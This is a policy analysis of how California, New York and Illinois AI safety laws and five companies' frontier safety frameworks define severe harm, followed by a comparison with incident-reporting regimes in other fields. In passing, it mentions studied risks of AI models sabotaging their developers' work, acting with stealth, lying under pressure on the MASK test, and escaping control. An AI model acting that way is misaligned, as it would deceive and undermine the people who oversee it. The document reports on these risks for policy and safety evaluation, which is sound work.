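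The lower casualty threshold was the only change that clearly widened the definition. The committee's list of changes describes the bill as narrower and omits this one, and its discussion of the definition does not explain it. If a gang used a model to launch a cyberattack that seriously injured 150 people, the July text would have covered it, but the September text would not. Only the September text would cover a model that injured 60 people while acting entirely alone. Attacks directed by people are the more familiar danger, so the changes probably narrowed the definition more than they widened it.

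The committee wrote that legislators had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". Winshell (2025) similarly reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that technology industry lobbying had weakened it. In letters reprinted in July, the California Chamber of Commerce and its allies called the definitions "vague and contradictory", objected to counting harm from a whole "scheme or course of conduct", and asked to exclude public data, nonmaterial contributions, blackmail, theft by deception and cyber threats. Legislators removed the "scheme" wording and excluded public data and nonmaterial contributions, but they kept extortion, theft by deception and cyberattacks that a model carries out alone.

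The Chamber of Progress also called the July definition vague, but its letter is weaker evidence because it criticised the phrase "materially likely" and a $100 million threshold for computing costs, neither of which appears in the committee's summary of the July bill. The summary refers to a "foreseeable and material risk" and measures computing in operations. The association may have been working from a different draft.

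The governor's experts had advised legislators to concentrate on marginal risk, meaning the risk added beyond that of existing technology such as search engines, and both sides appealed to this principle. Committee staff argued that every listed capability had previously required expert knowledge. The Chamber of Commerce replied that criminals already used ordinary software for ransomware attacks, so "assist in a cyberattack" covered an old danger. The Chamber had a point about the wording, since almost any programming tool can assist in an attack. But the bill also required a material contribution to a very large harm, which would exclude most trivial help.

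The changes to incident reporting are harder to justify by the reasons the industry gave. The Chamber of Commerce argued that a developer could not report incidents in systems that other companies controlled, and it wanted to remove "vague triggers". But the theft of a model's weights is a specific event, and it may well happen on the developer's own computers. Neither argument is a reason to require that someone be hurt before the developer must report the theft. According to the September analysis, the purpose of reporting is still to catch potential harms before they grow into catastrophes, and the new injury requirement makes that more difficult.

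After these amendments, the Chamber of Commerce still opposed the bill unless legislators changed it further, but its September letter concentrated on company size, trade secrets, whistleblowers and penalties. Anthropic endorsed the bill and praised it for relying on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before. In a letter that the Assembly privacy committee reprinted, the company added that the bill would formalise what it and several competitors already did. If so, the law would mainly stop companies from abandoning their present tests, and the exact breadth of its definition would matter less at first.

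### What New York traded

After New York legislators passed the RAISE Act, Governor Hochul proposed amendments that City & State New York (2025) described as a complete rewrite. The governor treated her proposal as a best offer, legislators were unwilling to weaken the bill so much, and talks seemed to reach a stalemate. Legislative leaders then won some changes.

In the final negotiations over the RAISE Act, New York legislators gave up the ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, their own definition of harm, and 90% of the maximum penalty amounts. An earlier amendment had already removed a requirement for outside audits, according to MultiState. In return, legislators got a signed law with a 72-hour reporting deadline and a state office that can write rules. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*,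 the core transparency requirements survived largely intact. Berman and Oberfield (2025), writing in the New York Law Journal, stressed the losses and concluded that the amendments had considerably reduced the bill's reach. Both descriptions are reasonable, because the law kept its disclosure rules but lost the release ban, which was its strongest duty.

The ban was the only provision that could have kept a dangerous model off the market. Under the amended act, a developer could publish an assessment showing a serious risk of mass casualties and still release the model if its own framework allowed it, though it might face lawsuits after a disaster.

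Hochul said she changed the bill because it lacked specificity. In the part of her memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), she called the changes "clarifications" and gave examples, including standard criteria for published frameworks. That description fits the changes to the framework rules but not the removal of the ban. Removing the ban ended the uncertainty about "unreasonable risk", which was certainly vague, but it also ended the duty. Legislators could have clarified the term instead by listing factors or setting a probability.

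The new definition of harm is not obviously clearer than the old one. The June 2025 text set out three conditions for harm that a person inflicted with a model's help, while California's wording relies on the phrase "materially contribute". Uniformity is a better explanation for the change, since a company operating in both states now has only one definition to learn.

### What Illinois adds

Illinois legislators copied the definition with very little dispute. The House passed SB 315 unanimously on 27 May 2026, and Capitol News Illinois' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that legislators modelled it on the other two laws, hoping to create a national standard. Representative Daniel Didech, a sponsor, told the House that the bill protected people against "the most catastrophic risks". Senator Mary Edly-Allen said in Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen’s landmark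 AI safety law to address catastrophic risks* that the aim was to have safeguards in place before a preventable catastrophe.

Opponents warned that the law's definition of "frontier" models could cover more companies than legislators intended as AI develops, according to Capitol Wolf's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. This is likely, because the threshold of 10^26 operations is fixed while companies keep using more computing power. The $500 million revenue test would still exempt smaller companies from the heaviest duties.

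A commentator quoted in the same article called the bill a positive step but a low baseline, and asked whether such modest standards would become the long-term norm. That is more likely when states copy each other's wording, because a state that then widens its definition loses the benefit of uniformity. The near-unanimous votes show that the narrow definition was politically acceptable, but not that three states independently judged it the best one, since New York and Illinois both started from California's wording.

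Illinois required outside audits, which California and New York had both dropped. Its legislators therefore didn't treat the burden of an audit as a decisive objection, though they accepted the rest of the compromise.

### How well the reasons explain the changes

Some amendments made the bills clearer. SB 53 no longer has two overlapping terms for danger, and its exclusion for share prices settles a question lawyers would otherwise have argued about. Clarifying a definition can widen it as easily as narrow it, but nearly all the changes to SB 53 narrowed it. Several also replaced one vague phrase with another, such as "limited human intervention" with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". SB 1047 still had no number for "mass casualties", the plainest gap in its definition, when it reached the governor. Many of the people asking for clarity therefore probably wanted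 a narrower law as well.

Opponents predicted high compliance costs, but their letters in the committee analyses contain no estimates. The best evidence on the other side comes from Anthropic, which had applied its safety framework to two major product launches and found the work a reasonable burden for a company able to spend $100 million on training a model. But Anthropic is well funded and was judging a plan it wrote itself. The compliance burden is a good reason to exempt small developers or drop an audit, but a poor explanation for narrowing the incident categories. Under the July version of SB 53, a report needed only the date, the reasons the incident qualified and a short, plain description. A developer whose weights had been stolen could have written one in an afternoon. The developer now has to find out whether anyone was hurt, which may take much longer.

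Once a developer releases an open-source model for anyone to download, it can't switch off the copies or see how people use them. Legislators responded by limiting SB 1047's shutdown duty to models that the developer controlled. They also exempted anyone who spent less than $10 million on computing to modify an existing model. These changes addressed developers' lack of control over copies, whereas a narrower definition of harm would not have, because a pathogen designed with a downloaded model is as deadly as one designed with a paid service. If a criminal spent $2 million adapting a free model to design a pathogen, the original developer could still have been liable under the August text, provided that its model had materially enabled the attack. SB 53's exclusions don't mention open-source models.

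Anthropic doubted that a new agency with no experience building frontier models could set good technical standards, and the Chamber of Commerce made a similar point about the Attorney General. Legislators removed the proposed agency from SB 1047. In SB 53, they replaced the Attorney General's power to redefine which developers the law covers with yearly advice from the Department of Technology. The concern was reasonable, because the state would have been regulating methods that companies were still inventing. But it conflicts with the demand for clarity, because without a regulator, companies may have to wait years for a court to interpret words like "material" and "meaningful". New York instead gave its Department of Financial Services what Davis Wright Tremaine calls broad rulemaking authority.

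## How company safety frameworks define severe harm and what gets tested

AI companies defined severe harm before any legislature did. Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research group GovAI, describes such frameworks as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU. State laws have since made the frameworks binding, so what a company tests for depends on both the legislature's definition and the company's own.

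### Five companies' definitions

OpenAI and Anthropic each have a voluntary safety framework and a separate one for regulatory compliance. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers its duties under SB 53 and the EU code. When OpenAI (2026) announced it on 28 May, the company said that its voluntary *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 remains the basis for how it handles the most serious risks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is voluntary, and its Frontier Compliance Framework covers SB 53. The other three documents are Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* and the framework that xAI (2026), the developer of Grok, adopted on 30 June.

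| Company | Date | Measure of severe harm | Risk areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, for regulators | May 2026 | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property losses from a single incident | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; manipulation |
| OpenAI, voluntary | April 2025 | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | The most serious risks from advanced AI |
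| Anthropic, voluntary | July 2026 | The most severe harms, such as threats to human existence; no general figure | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned models; automated research |
| Google DeepMind | April 2026 | Harm at "severe scale" | CBRN weapons; cyberattacks; manipulation; automated AI research and misalignment |
| Meta | April 2026 | "Large-scale casualties or significant financial loss" for cyberattacks | Chemical and biological weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control |
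| xAI | June 2026 | No figure | CBRN weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; manipulation |

OpenAI's voluntary threshold is far above California's. If "thousands" means at least 2,000 people and "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, OpenAI's threshold is 40 times California's for people and 200 times for money. OpenAI says it set the bar high so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size. Anthropic's first policy (2023) used almost the same figures and also required that the model "directly caused" the disaster, a much stricter test than SB 53's "materially contribute". Anthropic's current policy drops both the figures and the causal requirement, and uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense.

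xAI has changed its measure twice in a year. In August 2025, xAI (2025) concentrated on events causing more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. In December, two days before SB 53 took effect, xAI (2025) replaced those figures with the statute's definition, quoted in full. The June 2026 version contains neither.

A company cannot raise the statutory threshold by setting a higher one in its voluntary framework. Suppose a developer foresees a material risk that its model will give expert-level help to someone releasing nerve gas in a railway station, killing 300 people. That harm falls short of "severe harm" in OpenAI's voluntary framework, but the risk is a catastrophic risk under SB 53, so the developer's legally required framework must address it. OpenAI and Anthropic both accept this and give it as their reason for keeping their voluntary and legally required frameworks separate.

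In practice, a company could still design its tests around the larger disaster and reuse them for the smaller one. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns new kinds of weapon that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. A model could fall well short of that threshold and still help kill 300 people. Anthropic's threshold for known weapons would probably cover many such cases, though it too requires "serious potential for catastrophic damages". Google DeepMind has addressed the gap more directly. In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) sharpened its "critical capability levels" to single out the gravest threats, and in April 2026 it added "tracked" levels below them, including one for weapons attacks that could do "significant but not severe harm".

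Even OpenAI's framework for regulators differs slightly from SB 53. It refers to more than 50 fatalities, whereas the law counts serious injuries as well as deaths. A chemical attack that killed 10 people and blinded 200 would meet the law's threshold but not OpenAI's. This difference probably has no legal effect, because OpenAI presents its figure as one example and promises elsewhere to cover catastrophic risks as California defines them. But an engineer designing a test is more likely to read the company's framework than the statute.

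In a June 2026 policy proposal, Anthropic (2026) recommended that future laws define catastrophic risk in line with SB 53, rather than copy the company's own definition. Using different definitions is consistent if the statutory figure is meant as a minimum for every large developer and the company's definition as a guide to what its staff should worry about most.

### Attacks that people direct

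Company definitions require harm on a larger scale than SB 53 does, but they often include more causes. The hypothetical attack on the hospitals and power supply falls outside California's definition partly because a gang directed it. OpenAI nevertheless assesses whether its models make large cyberattacks significantly easier for malicious actors, and Google DeepMind assesses whether its models could assist in an attack. xAI concentrates on cases where a model works "in concert with human actors". These companies have therefore undertaken to look for ordinary misuse even though California's definition leaves it out, so the statute's narrowness matters less for testing than for reporting or penalties.

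Meta counts large losses from automated scams among its catastrophic outcomes. In such a scam, a model might run tens of thousands of fake accounts, win victims' trust over weeks and move the money. SB 53 would rarely cover these losses, because people usually direct such schemes and the losses come from many separate incidents.

In other respects Meta's definition is the narrower one. Meta includes a risk only if it meets four criteria:

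- Someone can describe a plausible path to the outcome and simulate it.
- The harm would be large-scale and devastating.
- Existing tools could not bring it about at the same scale or cost, or by the same kind of attacker, without general-purpose AI.
- The harm would be immediate, or impossible to remedy once it began.

A slow outbreak that doctors could partly contain might not satisfy the last criterion, even if it killed 60 people, enough to meet SB 53's death threshold. Meta leaves gradual or partly remediable harms to other safety processes that its framework does not describe.

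### From a harm to a test

No one can test directly whether a model will cause a catastrophe, so companies break the question into smaller ones. For biological weapons the sequence runs roughly as follows:

1. **Harm.** The company names an outcome it wants to prevent, such as an attack with a known pathogen.
2. **Scenario.** It works out who might do this and where they would get stuck. With outside experts, xAI identified steps that included planning, getting round controls on laboratory supplies, obtaining a pathogen and carrying out the experiments.
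3. **Capability threshold.** It describes the ability that would get an attacker past those obstacles. In Anthropic's 2025 version, this was the ability to give significant help to people with basic scientific training.
4. **Evaluation.** It measures something safer that stands in for the dangerous ability. A model might answer questions about practical virology, or look for a deliberate mistake in a laboratory protocol. Researchers can also compare novices working with and without the model.
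5. **Safeguard.** If the model reaches the threshold, or the company can't rule this out, it adds protections before release.

Test scores are incomplete evidence of whether a model could enable severe harm. Suppose novices score 30 out of 100 on a planning exercise using only the internet, and 60 with the model's help. The model has doubled their score, but the threshold refers to "significant" help without specifying whether doubling is enough. The exercise also doesn't show whether someone with a good plan could carry it out in a laboratory. OpenAI accepts that some of its tests can help show that a model is below a threshold but cannot establish that it has reached one. It makes the final decision by "holistic judgment".

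Anthropic went through this sequence in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. The CBRN-3 threshold called for a package of protections named ASL-3. While preparing the model, Anthropic decided to apply them whether or not it had established that they were necessary, partly to get practice using them. It then activated them without having confirmed that the model had reached the threshold. The harm definition shaped what the company looked for, but it applied the protections because it was willing to act while still in doubt. Anthropic (2026) had earlier outlined the planned safeguards: access controls, filters that check requests and answers in real time, slower monitoring afterwards, and a rapid response when someone finds a way round the filters.

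Later system cards, the reports that companies issue with their models, show the same difficulty with another danger. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research. But in the system cards for that model and Opus 4.5, it acknowledged that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgments than it would like. It therefore published a separate report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage its developers' work. Two weeks later it rewrote the whole policy, and in April it rewrote the threshold again.

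### What a model is compared with

Several companies measure the extra help a model gives against a baseline that stays fixed as the technology improves. This avoids comparing each new model with a rival's latest one, a problem that SB 53 only partly prevents. OpenAI compares a model's help to novices with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's threshold for new weapons suggests a baseline of a world with only the best AI models of 2023, and Google DeepMind compares its models with a world without generative AI.

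Competitors' models can affect what a company does with a model that has crossed its risk threshold. Google DeepMind considers whether other public models are equally capable and less well protected, in which case its own release would probably add little risk. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a competitor had already released a similar one. Anthropic now separates what it will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and its board must approve any decision to proceed in which an argument about rivals plays a major part. Two companies could therefore agree that such models are dangerous under a fixed definition, yet each release one because the other has.

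### Weapons and manipulation

Harmful manipulation is the best available case for checking whether listing a harm in a law or code changes what companies test, because the EU code requires signatories to assess it and the American laws don't mention it. The code and the laws all cover weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control in some form.

| Company | Weapons | Cyberattacks | Loss of control | Manipulation |
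|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Three tiers | Three tiers | Three tiers, mostly exploratory | No tiers |
| Google DeepMind | One critical and one tracked level | One critical level | One tracked level for stealth; two critical levels for automated AI research | One critical level, marked exploratory |
| Meta | Five scenarios, chemical and biological only | Three scenarios | Four scenarios | Not among its three risk areas |
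| xAI | Own section | Own section | Own section | Named, but without a section |
| Anthropic | Two thresholds, chemical and biological only | In its compliance framework | One threshold for misaligned models, one for automated research | Not among its thresholds |

The timing suggests that companies added manipulation to their frameworks because of the code. In April 2025, OpenAI removed manipulation from its voluntary framework. According to Fortune, it planned to handle the risk by restricting political uses in its terms of service and watching for violations. The code appeared that July, and in September Google DeepMind added manipulation to its framework, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). OpenAI restored manipulation in May 2026, in its framework for regulators. xAI's December 2025 framework had two categories, malicious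 use and loss of control, but by June 2026 it had the code's four risks, with footnotes crediting the code.

The effect on testing is much weaker. Google DeepMind told Axios that it had developed new evaluations for manipulation, some with human participants. OpenAI is still "in the early stages" of working out an approach, and argues that monitoring after release suits many of these risks better than testing beforehand. That is reasonable for influence campaigns, since the damage depends on how many accounts an operator runs and who believes them. But Google DeepMind's work shows that some testing is possible. The code also requires signatories to define measurable tiers for manipulation, as it does for weapons, and OpenAI has left the space for them in its framework blank.

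When legislators named weapons risks, they were mostly naming what companies already tested for. Anthropic had committed to assessing catastrophic misuse in 2023, before any of these laws existed. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found twelve developers with published policies, all written before SB 53 took effect. Comparing only frameworks written in 2026 could therefore give the false impression that companies test for weapons because the law names them. Manipulation was listed before companies tested for it, and the listing led them to add a heading to their frameworks quickly but tests slowly.

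The documents also support Hacker and colleagues' expectation that companies would concentrate on the four named risks. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI each ended up with four areas that roughly match the code's, and none added a fifth, such as discrimination. xAI mentions fundamental rights only as something the four risks might affect.

A framework's risk headings also affect disclosure, because later reports use them. Meta promises a "preparedness report" with each major release, giving results and its reasons for deployment in each risk area. It published the one for its Muse Spark model alongside the framework, in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). Anthropic's periodic Risk Reports must cover at least the dangers in its policy. Either company can include a manipulation test in its reports, but neither commits to doing so in its framework.

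### Independent reviews

Outside reviewers have mostly compared the frameworks' texts, which is useful for finding gaps. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) compared the companies' frameworks line by line with the measures in the EU code. It covered eight companies and listed frameworks for five of them: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. METR looked for common components, such as capability thresholds, without grading them.

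Independent scoring of the frameworks has been harsher. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate, because the frameworks used words like "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Most scored close to zero for committing to look for unknown risks, and the broad part of the European definition depends on that search.

For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a panel of reviewers graded companies on their wider conduct. The three that failed were xAI in the United States, DeepSeek in China and Mistral in Europe. xAI failed even though its framework closely follows the code's headings. However, the grades can't isolate the effect of a definition, because the reviewers also considered matters such as military contracts, for which they criticised Anthropic.

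A published framework is good evidence of what a company is willing to promise, but not of what its staff do. Parts of xAI's June 2026 framework match OpenAI's, published a month earlier, almost word for word. Both companies promise to "review the risk tiers" for each kind of risk before accepting it. OpenAI sets out tiers for three of its four risks, but xAI's framework doesn't contain any. Readers can't tell whether xAI has tiers in an internal document or borrowed a description of a process it doesn't use.

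Companies sometimes disclose flaws in their own testing. In a 2024 review of the first year of its safety policy, Anthropic reported that some of its tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as having it reason step by step. These omissions make a model look safer than it is. Anthropic judged the effect on risk minimal, but outsiders reading only the policy would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

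Better evidence would have to come from someone with access. Anthropic plans a yearly outside review that will check whether it followed its main procedures, but not whether the resulting decisions were right. It must get an outside review of a Risk Report only if its trustees request one, or if the report both covers a model able to automate AI research and omits important information. Illinois's audits, which begin in 2028, will cover more companies.

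### Bound by their own words

When it announced the compliance framework, Anthropic argued that SB 53, by making frameworks binding, would stop companies from quietly abandoning their commitments as competition grew. But each company chooses the wording that others will later enforce. A cautious lawyer will prefer a vague promise because an exact one is easier to break and the breach is easier to prove. Critics have already accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework.

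xAI's two most recent versions show what is at stake. In December 2025, xAI set two numerical conditions for releasing a model. It had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and it had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test that compares a model's neutral answers with those it gives under pressure to lie. If a model answered 24 of 400 restricted questions, or 6%, releasing it would have broken the framework, and an enforcer could have proved this by division. The June 2026 version has no such numbers. xAI now promises to release a model only if it finds the risks "acceptable", so an enforcer would have to challenge the company's judgment. Its promise about weapons tests also became weaker. Where xAI had written that it "utilizes" public benchmarks, it now "may utilize" them.

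SB 53 is a plausible reason xAI removed the numbers, but the dates don't prove it. The numbers were still in the document two days before the law took effect. xAI may have removed them because the tests had become outdated or because it was rewriting the document around the European code, and it may still use them internally.

Anthropic's changes are just as hard to attribute to SB 53. GovAI recounts that Anthropic's earlier policies committed it to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. The February 2026 version, which came eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, replaced that commitment with goals that Anthropic describes as "not hard commitments", alongside recommendations for the industry that it "cannot commit to following" alone. Anthropic cites competition, arguing that if one careful company stopped while others carried on, the least careful would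 set the pace. That argument would apply without any law, and the voluntary policy is separate from Anthropic's SB 53 framework.

Companies have also loosened exact promises even though they faced no penalty for breaking them. In 2024 Anthropic found that it had finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months. It said the longer interval would avoid rushed, lower-quality work, which may well be true. Embarrassment over a missed deadline was enough to prompt the change, and a legal penalty would add to the pressure to loosen such promises.

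While some companies have promised less, others have expanded their frameworks. Meta's 2026 framework added loss of control and described scenarios for each danger, and Google DeepMind added its tracked levels after SB 53 took effect. The American fine is small for companies of this size, so reputation and the much larger European penalties probably matter more to them. Those incentives may encourage companies to give more detail, since the European Commission can ask a signatory to justify a vague answer.

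SB 53 also lets a developer change its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company that expects its next model to fail a test can therefore rewrite the test first. Outsiders can see the change and the stated reason, but the law doesn't require the reason to be good.

The case for letting companies write their own thresholds is that they can be far more exact than a legislature. SB 53 refers to "expert-level assistance" with a weapon. Anthropic describes a team with millions of dollars and recent doctoral graduates, and asks whether a model could replace a specialist of whom there are perhaps hundreds in the world. Its threshold for automated AI research includes a doubling in the rate of progress, and it spells out the arithmetic. If a normal year's progress is equivalent to multiplying computing power by 9, a doubled rate means two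 years' progress in one, which is equivalent to multiplying it by 81 (9 × 9), not 18. When readers pointed out that an earlier wording was ambiguous, Anthropic corrected it within six weeks, faster than a legislature could have.

An exact threshold can still be weak. xAI's limit of 1 in 20 would have let a model answer up to 19 of 400 restricted questions. If 15 of the 400 were about getting around controls on laboratory supplies, the model could have answered all 15 and passed. The honesty limit would have allowed a model that lied 49% of the time under pressure. Yet anyone could see these faults because the numbers were public, which would not be possible with a standard like "acceptable". A legislature could require each framework to include a numerical pass mark for every listed danger. Companies would still set their own limits, but everyone could see if a company loosened one from 1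 in 20 to 1 in 5.

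## What happened under reporting laws in other fields

The AI laws are too new to have produced many incident reports, but governments have used similar wording in other fields, sometimes for decades. Definitions in those fields range from anything a pilot considers unsafe to cyberattacks serious enough to matter to investors.

| Regime | What must or may be reported or assessed | Timing |
|---|---|---|
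| EU data protection law | A personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours |
| US securities rules | A cyber incident that the company has judged material | Four business days after that judgment |
| US critical infrastructure law (CIRCIA), not yet in force | A substantial cyber incident, or a ransom payment | 72 hours, or 24 hours for a ransom |
| EU Digital Services Act | Systemic risks from a very large platform | Yearly |
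| US aviation safety reporting | Anything that a pilot or other aviation worker thinks affected safety | Voluntary, but within 10 days to gain protection from penalties |

### Data breaches in Europe

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, a company must notify its regulator of a personal data breach "unless the personal data breach is unlikely to result in a risk" (quoted in LexBlog, 2025). A company that is unsure about the risk therefore has to report. For example, if an employee leaves a laptop holding 200 customers' addresses on a train and no one knows who picked it up, the company must notify because it can't show that a risk is unlikely. Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus and incident reporting* calls the test "a relatively low bar" but paraphrases it as covering breaches "likely to result in a risk", which might let the same company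 avoid reporting.

DLA Piper's *GDPR fines and data breach survey* (2026) reports an average of 443 breach notices a day in the year to 27 January 2026, or about 160,000 for the year. The figure is approximate because some countries publish no data and the firm extrapolated from others. DLA Piper describes regulators as "inundated" and keen to focus on serious incidents.

The daily average of breach notices rose 22% from 363 a year earlier, although the legal test did not change. DLA Piper isn't sure why, but suggests more cyberattacks, more media attention and new reporting laws as possible causes. A large number of notices therefore doesn't prove that a definition is too broad. Better evidence would be the share of notices that turned out to be trivial, along with an estimate of how many breaches companies never reported.

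Companies have a reason to report too much. The GDPR's maximum fine for failing to notify is €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. If a notice costs €2,000 to prepare and staying silent carries a 1% chance of a €1 million fine, the expected cost of silence is €10,000, five times the cost of the notice. But the GDPR's best-known fines are poor evidence of how strictly regulators enforce this duty. Meta's record €1.2 billion fine was for transferring personal data to the United States, and TikTok's €530 million fine was for transferring it to China.

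In 2021, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, published 18 worked examples of when to report a data breach. The examples may have made decisions easier, but the number of notices still reached a record four years later. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed requiring companies to notify regulators only of breaches likely to cause a "high risk". Companies would have 96 hours instead of 72, and would use a common form and a single website. This proposal is separate from the AI amendments that the EU adopted in July 2026. It was still not law on 20 August 2026, according to Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline* (2026).

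The higher threshold would probably excuse the company with the lost laptop from reporting, but it could also keep regulators from seeing a pattern across companies. If one software flaw exposed a few harmless-looking records at each of 500 companies, perhaps none would have a breach risky enough to report, and regulators might learn of the flaw only when someone used it to cause more serious harm.

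### Cyber incidents at public companies

American securities rules define cybersecurity incidents broadly but require companies to disclose only material ones. According to JD Supra's *SEC Adopts New Rule on Cybersecurity*, an incident is an unauthorised occurrence, or a series of related ones, that "jeopardizes" a company's systems or information, even if no harm results. Whether an incident is material depends on how likely it is to matter to a reasonable investor.

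The SEC (2023) adopted the rules to "enhance and standardize" disclosure, but the first filings contained little of use to investors. Bloomberg Law's *Companies Take Conservative Approach to New SEC Rules* found that seven of the first ten companies to file were unsure whether their incident was material. Only one, the clothing company VF Corp, said its incident had a material impact, and it had not determined the effect on its finances.

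Companies that filed before judging an incident material had no duty to do so. They probably filed in case the SEC later accused them of delay, which fits the prediction from legal theory that vague duties can make companies overcautious.

The SEC's staff tried to correct this in May 2024. *Disclosure of Cybersecurity Incidents Determined To Be Material and Other Cybersecurity Incidents* (Gerding, 2024) encouraged companies to use Item 1.05 of the disclosure form only for incidents they had judged material, and to report others under a different item, such as Item 8.01. Gerding, who directed the SEC's Division of Corporation Finance, was concerned that investors would otherwise mistake minor incidents for serious ones. The statement had no legal force, but staff followed it with 14 letters about particular filings. Debevoise's *Lessons Learned* (2025) counted the filings made before and after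 the statement.

| | Before the guidance (about 5 months) | After it, to the end of 2024 (about 7 months) |
|---|---|---|
| Companies using Item 1.05 | 17 | 9 |
| Of these, companies that identified a material impact in their first filing | 2 | 5 |
| Companies using Item 8.01 | 6 | 28 |

Companies made about five disclosures a month both before and after the guidance, but mostly moved them from one heading to the other. The reports under Item 1.05 became more informative, since the share identifying a material impact rose from 12% to 56%, although these percentages are based on few reports. Regulators can therefore separate serious reports from precautionary ones without discouraging the precautionary ones, at least when companies want to make them.

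The guidance did less to settle what "material" means. AT&T disclosed that hackers had stolen call and text records for nearly all its customers, but said it had not yet determined whether the incident would materially affect its finances or operations. It argued that an incident could be material even without material impacts to disclose, and SEC staff disagreed. If AT&T and the SEC staff could disagree about the word after a theft that large, an AI developer and an attorney general could easily disagree about "materially contribute".

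Companies now rarely use the mandatory heading, Item 1.05. By May 2026, 29 companies had filed under it and 50 under Item 8.01, according to ComplianceHub.Wiki's *SEC Cybersecurity 8-K Disclosure Two-Year Tracker 2026* (2026), which reports an update of Debevoise's count. Debevoise had found 26 companies under Item 1.05 in February 2025, so if both counts used the same method, only three more companies had used that heading in 15 months. There may have been few material incidents, or companies may have been too quick to decide that theirs were immaterial. The filings don't show which, because a company that decides an incident is immaterial doesn't have to publish its reasons.

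The SEC's cyber rule seems to have led companies to disclose more incidents, but not in much detail. A study by the law firm Paul Hastings, described in IT Brew's *SEC cyber rule brought more disclosures in first year* (2025), found that companies disclosed 60% more cyber incidents after the rule took effect, but described a material impact for fewer than 10% of them. Bloomberg Law's *2024's SEC Cybersecurity 8-Ks* (2025) found that companies reported quickly but gave only the bare minimum of detail.

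Investors lost less than many companies had feared. Intelligize's *Cyber Disclosure Rules Yet to Cause Market Declines Once Feared* cites research by the consultancy FGS Global, which found far fewer filings than expected after nine months. Share prices fell by an average of 0.7% on the first trading day after disclosure.

In SIFMA's *SEC Cyber Disclosure Rule Endangers Victims and Fails to Advance Investor Protections* (2025), banks' trade associations asked the SEC to rescind the rule, arguing that it put victims of cyberattacks at greater risk. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Banks Urge SEC to Repeal Cyber Disclosure Rule* describes one such risk, in which ransomware gangs threaten victims over disclosures the victims have not made. The associations, which had opposed the rule before it was adopted, said that confusion had persisted despite the SEC's guidance. In SIFMA's *Joint Trades Letter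 on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026), they also asked for the repeal of the yearly disclosures about cyber risk.

Most of these drawbacks come from publishing reports, so they don't apply well to AI developers, who send incident reports to the authorities. The rules on when the deadline begins are a more useful comparison. The SEC's four days start only when a company judges an incident material, which gives the company some control over the date, though it must not delay that judgment unreasonably. The 72 hours in New York and Illinois start when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, which leaves less room for a slow internal debate.

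The SEC has also penalised false statements about cyber incidents. In January 2021, the bank Flagstar announced that it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer information. According to the SEC, the bank had learned the day before that attackers had taken customers' names, account numbers and other data. Flagstar settled for $3.5 million in December 2024 without admitting the findings. Its announcement predates the new disclosure rule. California's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk could support similar cases, in which an enforcer compares what a company said with what its staff knew.

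### The unfinished American infrastructure rule

Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in March 2022 but left the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to decide which organisations and incidents it would cover. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024. An incident would be reportable if it met any one of four tests, which Fein, Skeath and Leslie (2026), in *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*, list as follows:

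- a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability
- a serious effect on safety and resilience
- a significant disruption of operations
- a significant compromise through a third party

The affected system does not have to be critical infrastructure itself. If an attack shut down a water company's payroll system for two weeks, the company might have to report it even though the water kept flowing. *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026) recounts critics' warnings that the proposed definition would flood CISA with reports of little importance. At public meetings in June 2026, CISA repeatedly asked such critics for specific wording and objective criteria but did not commit to narrowing the definition.

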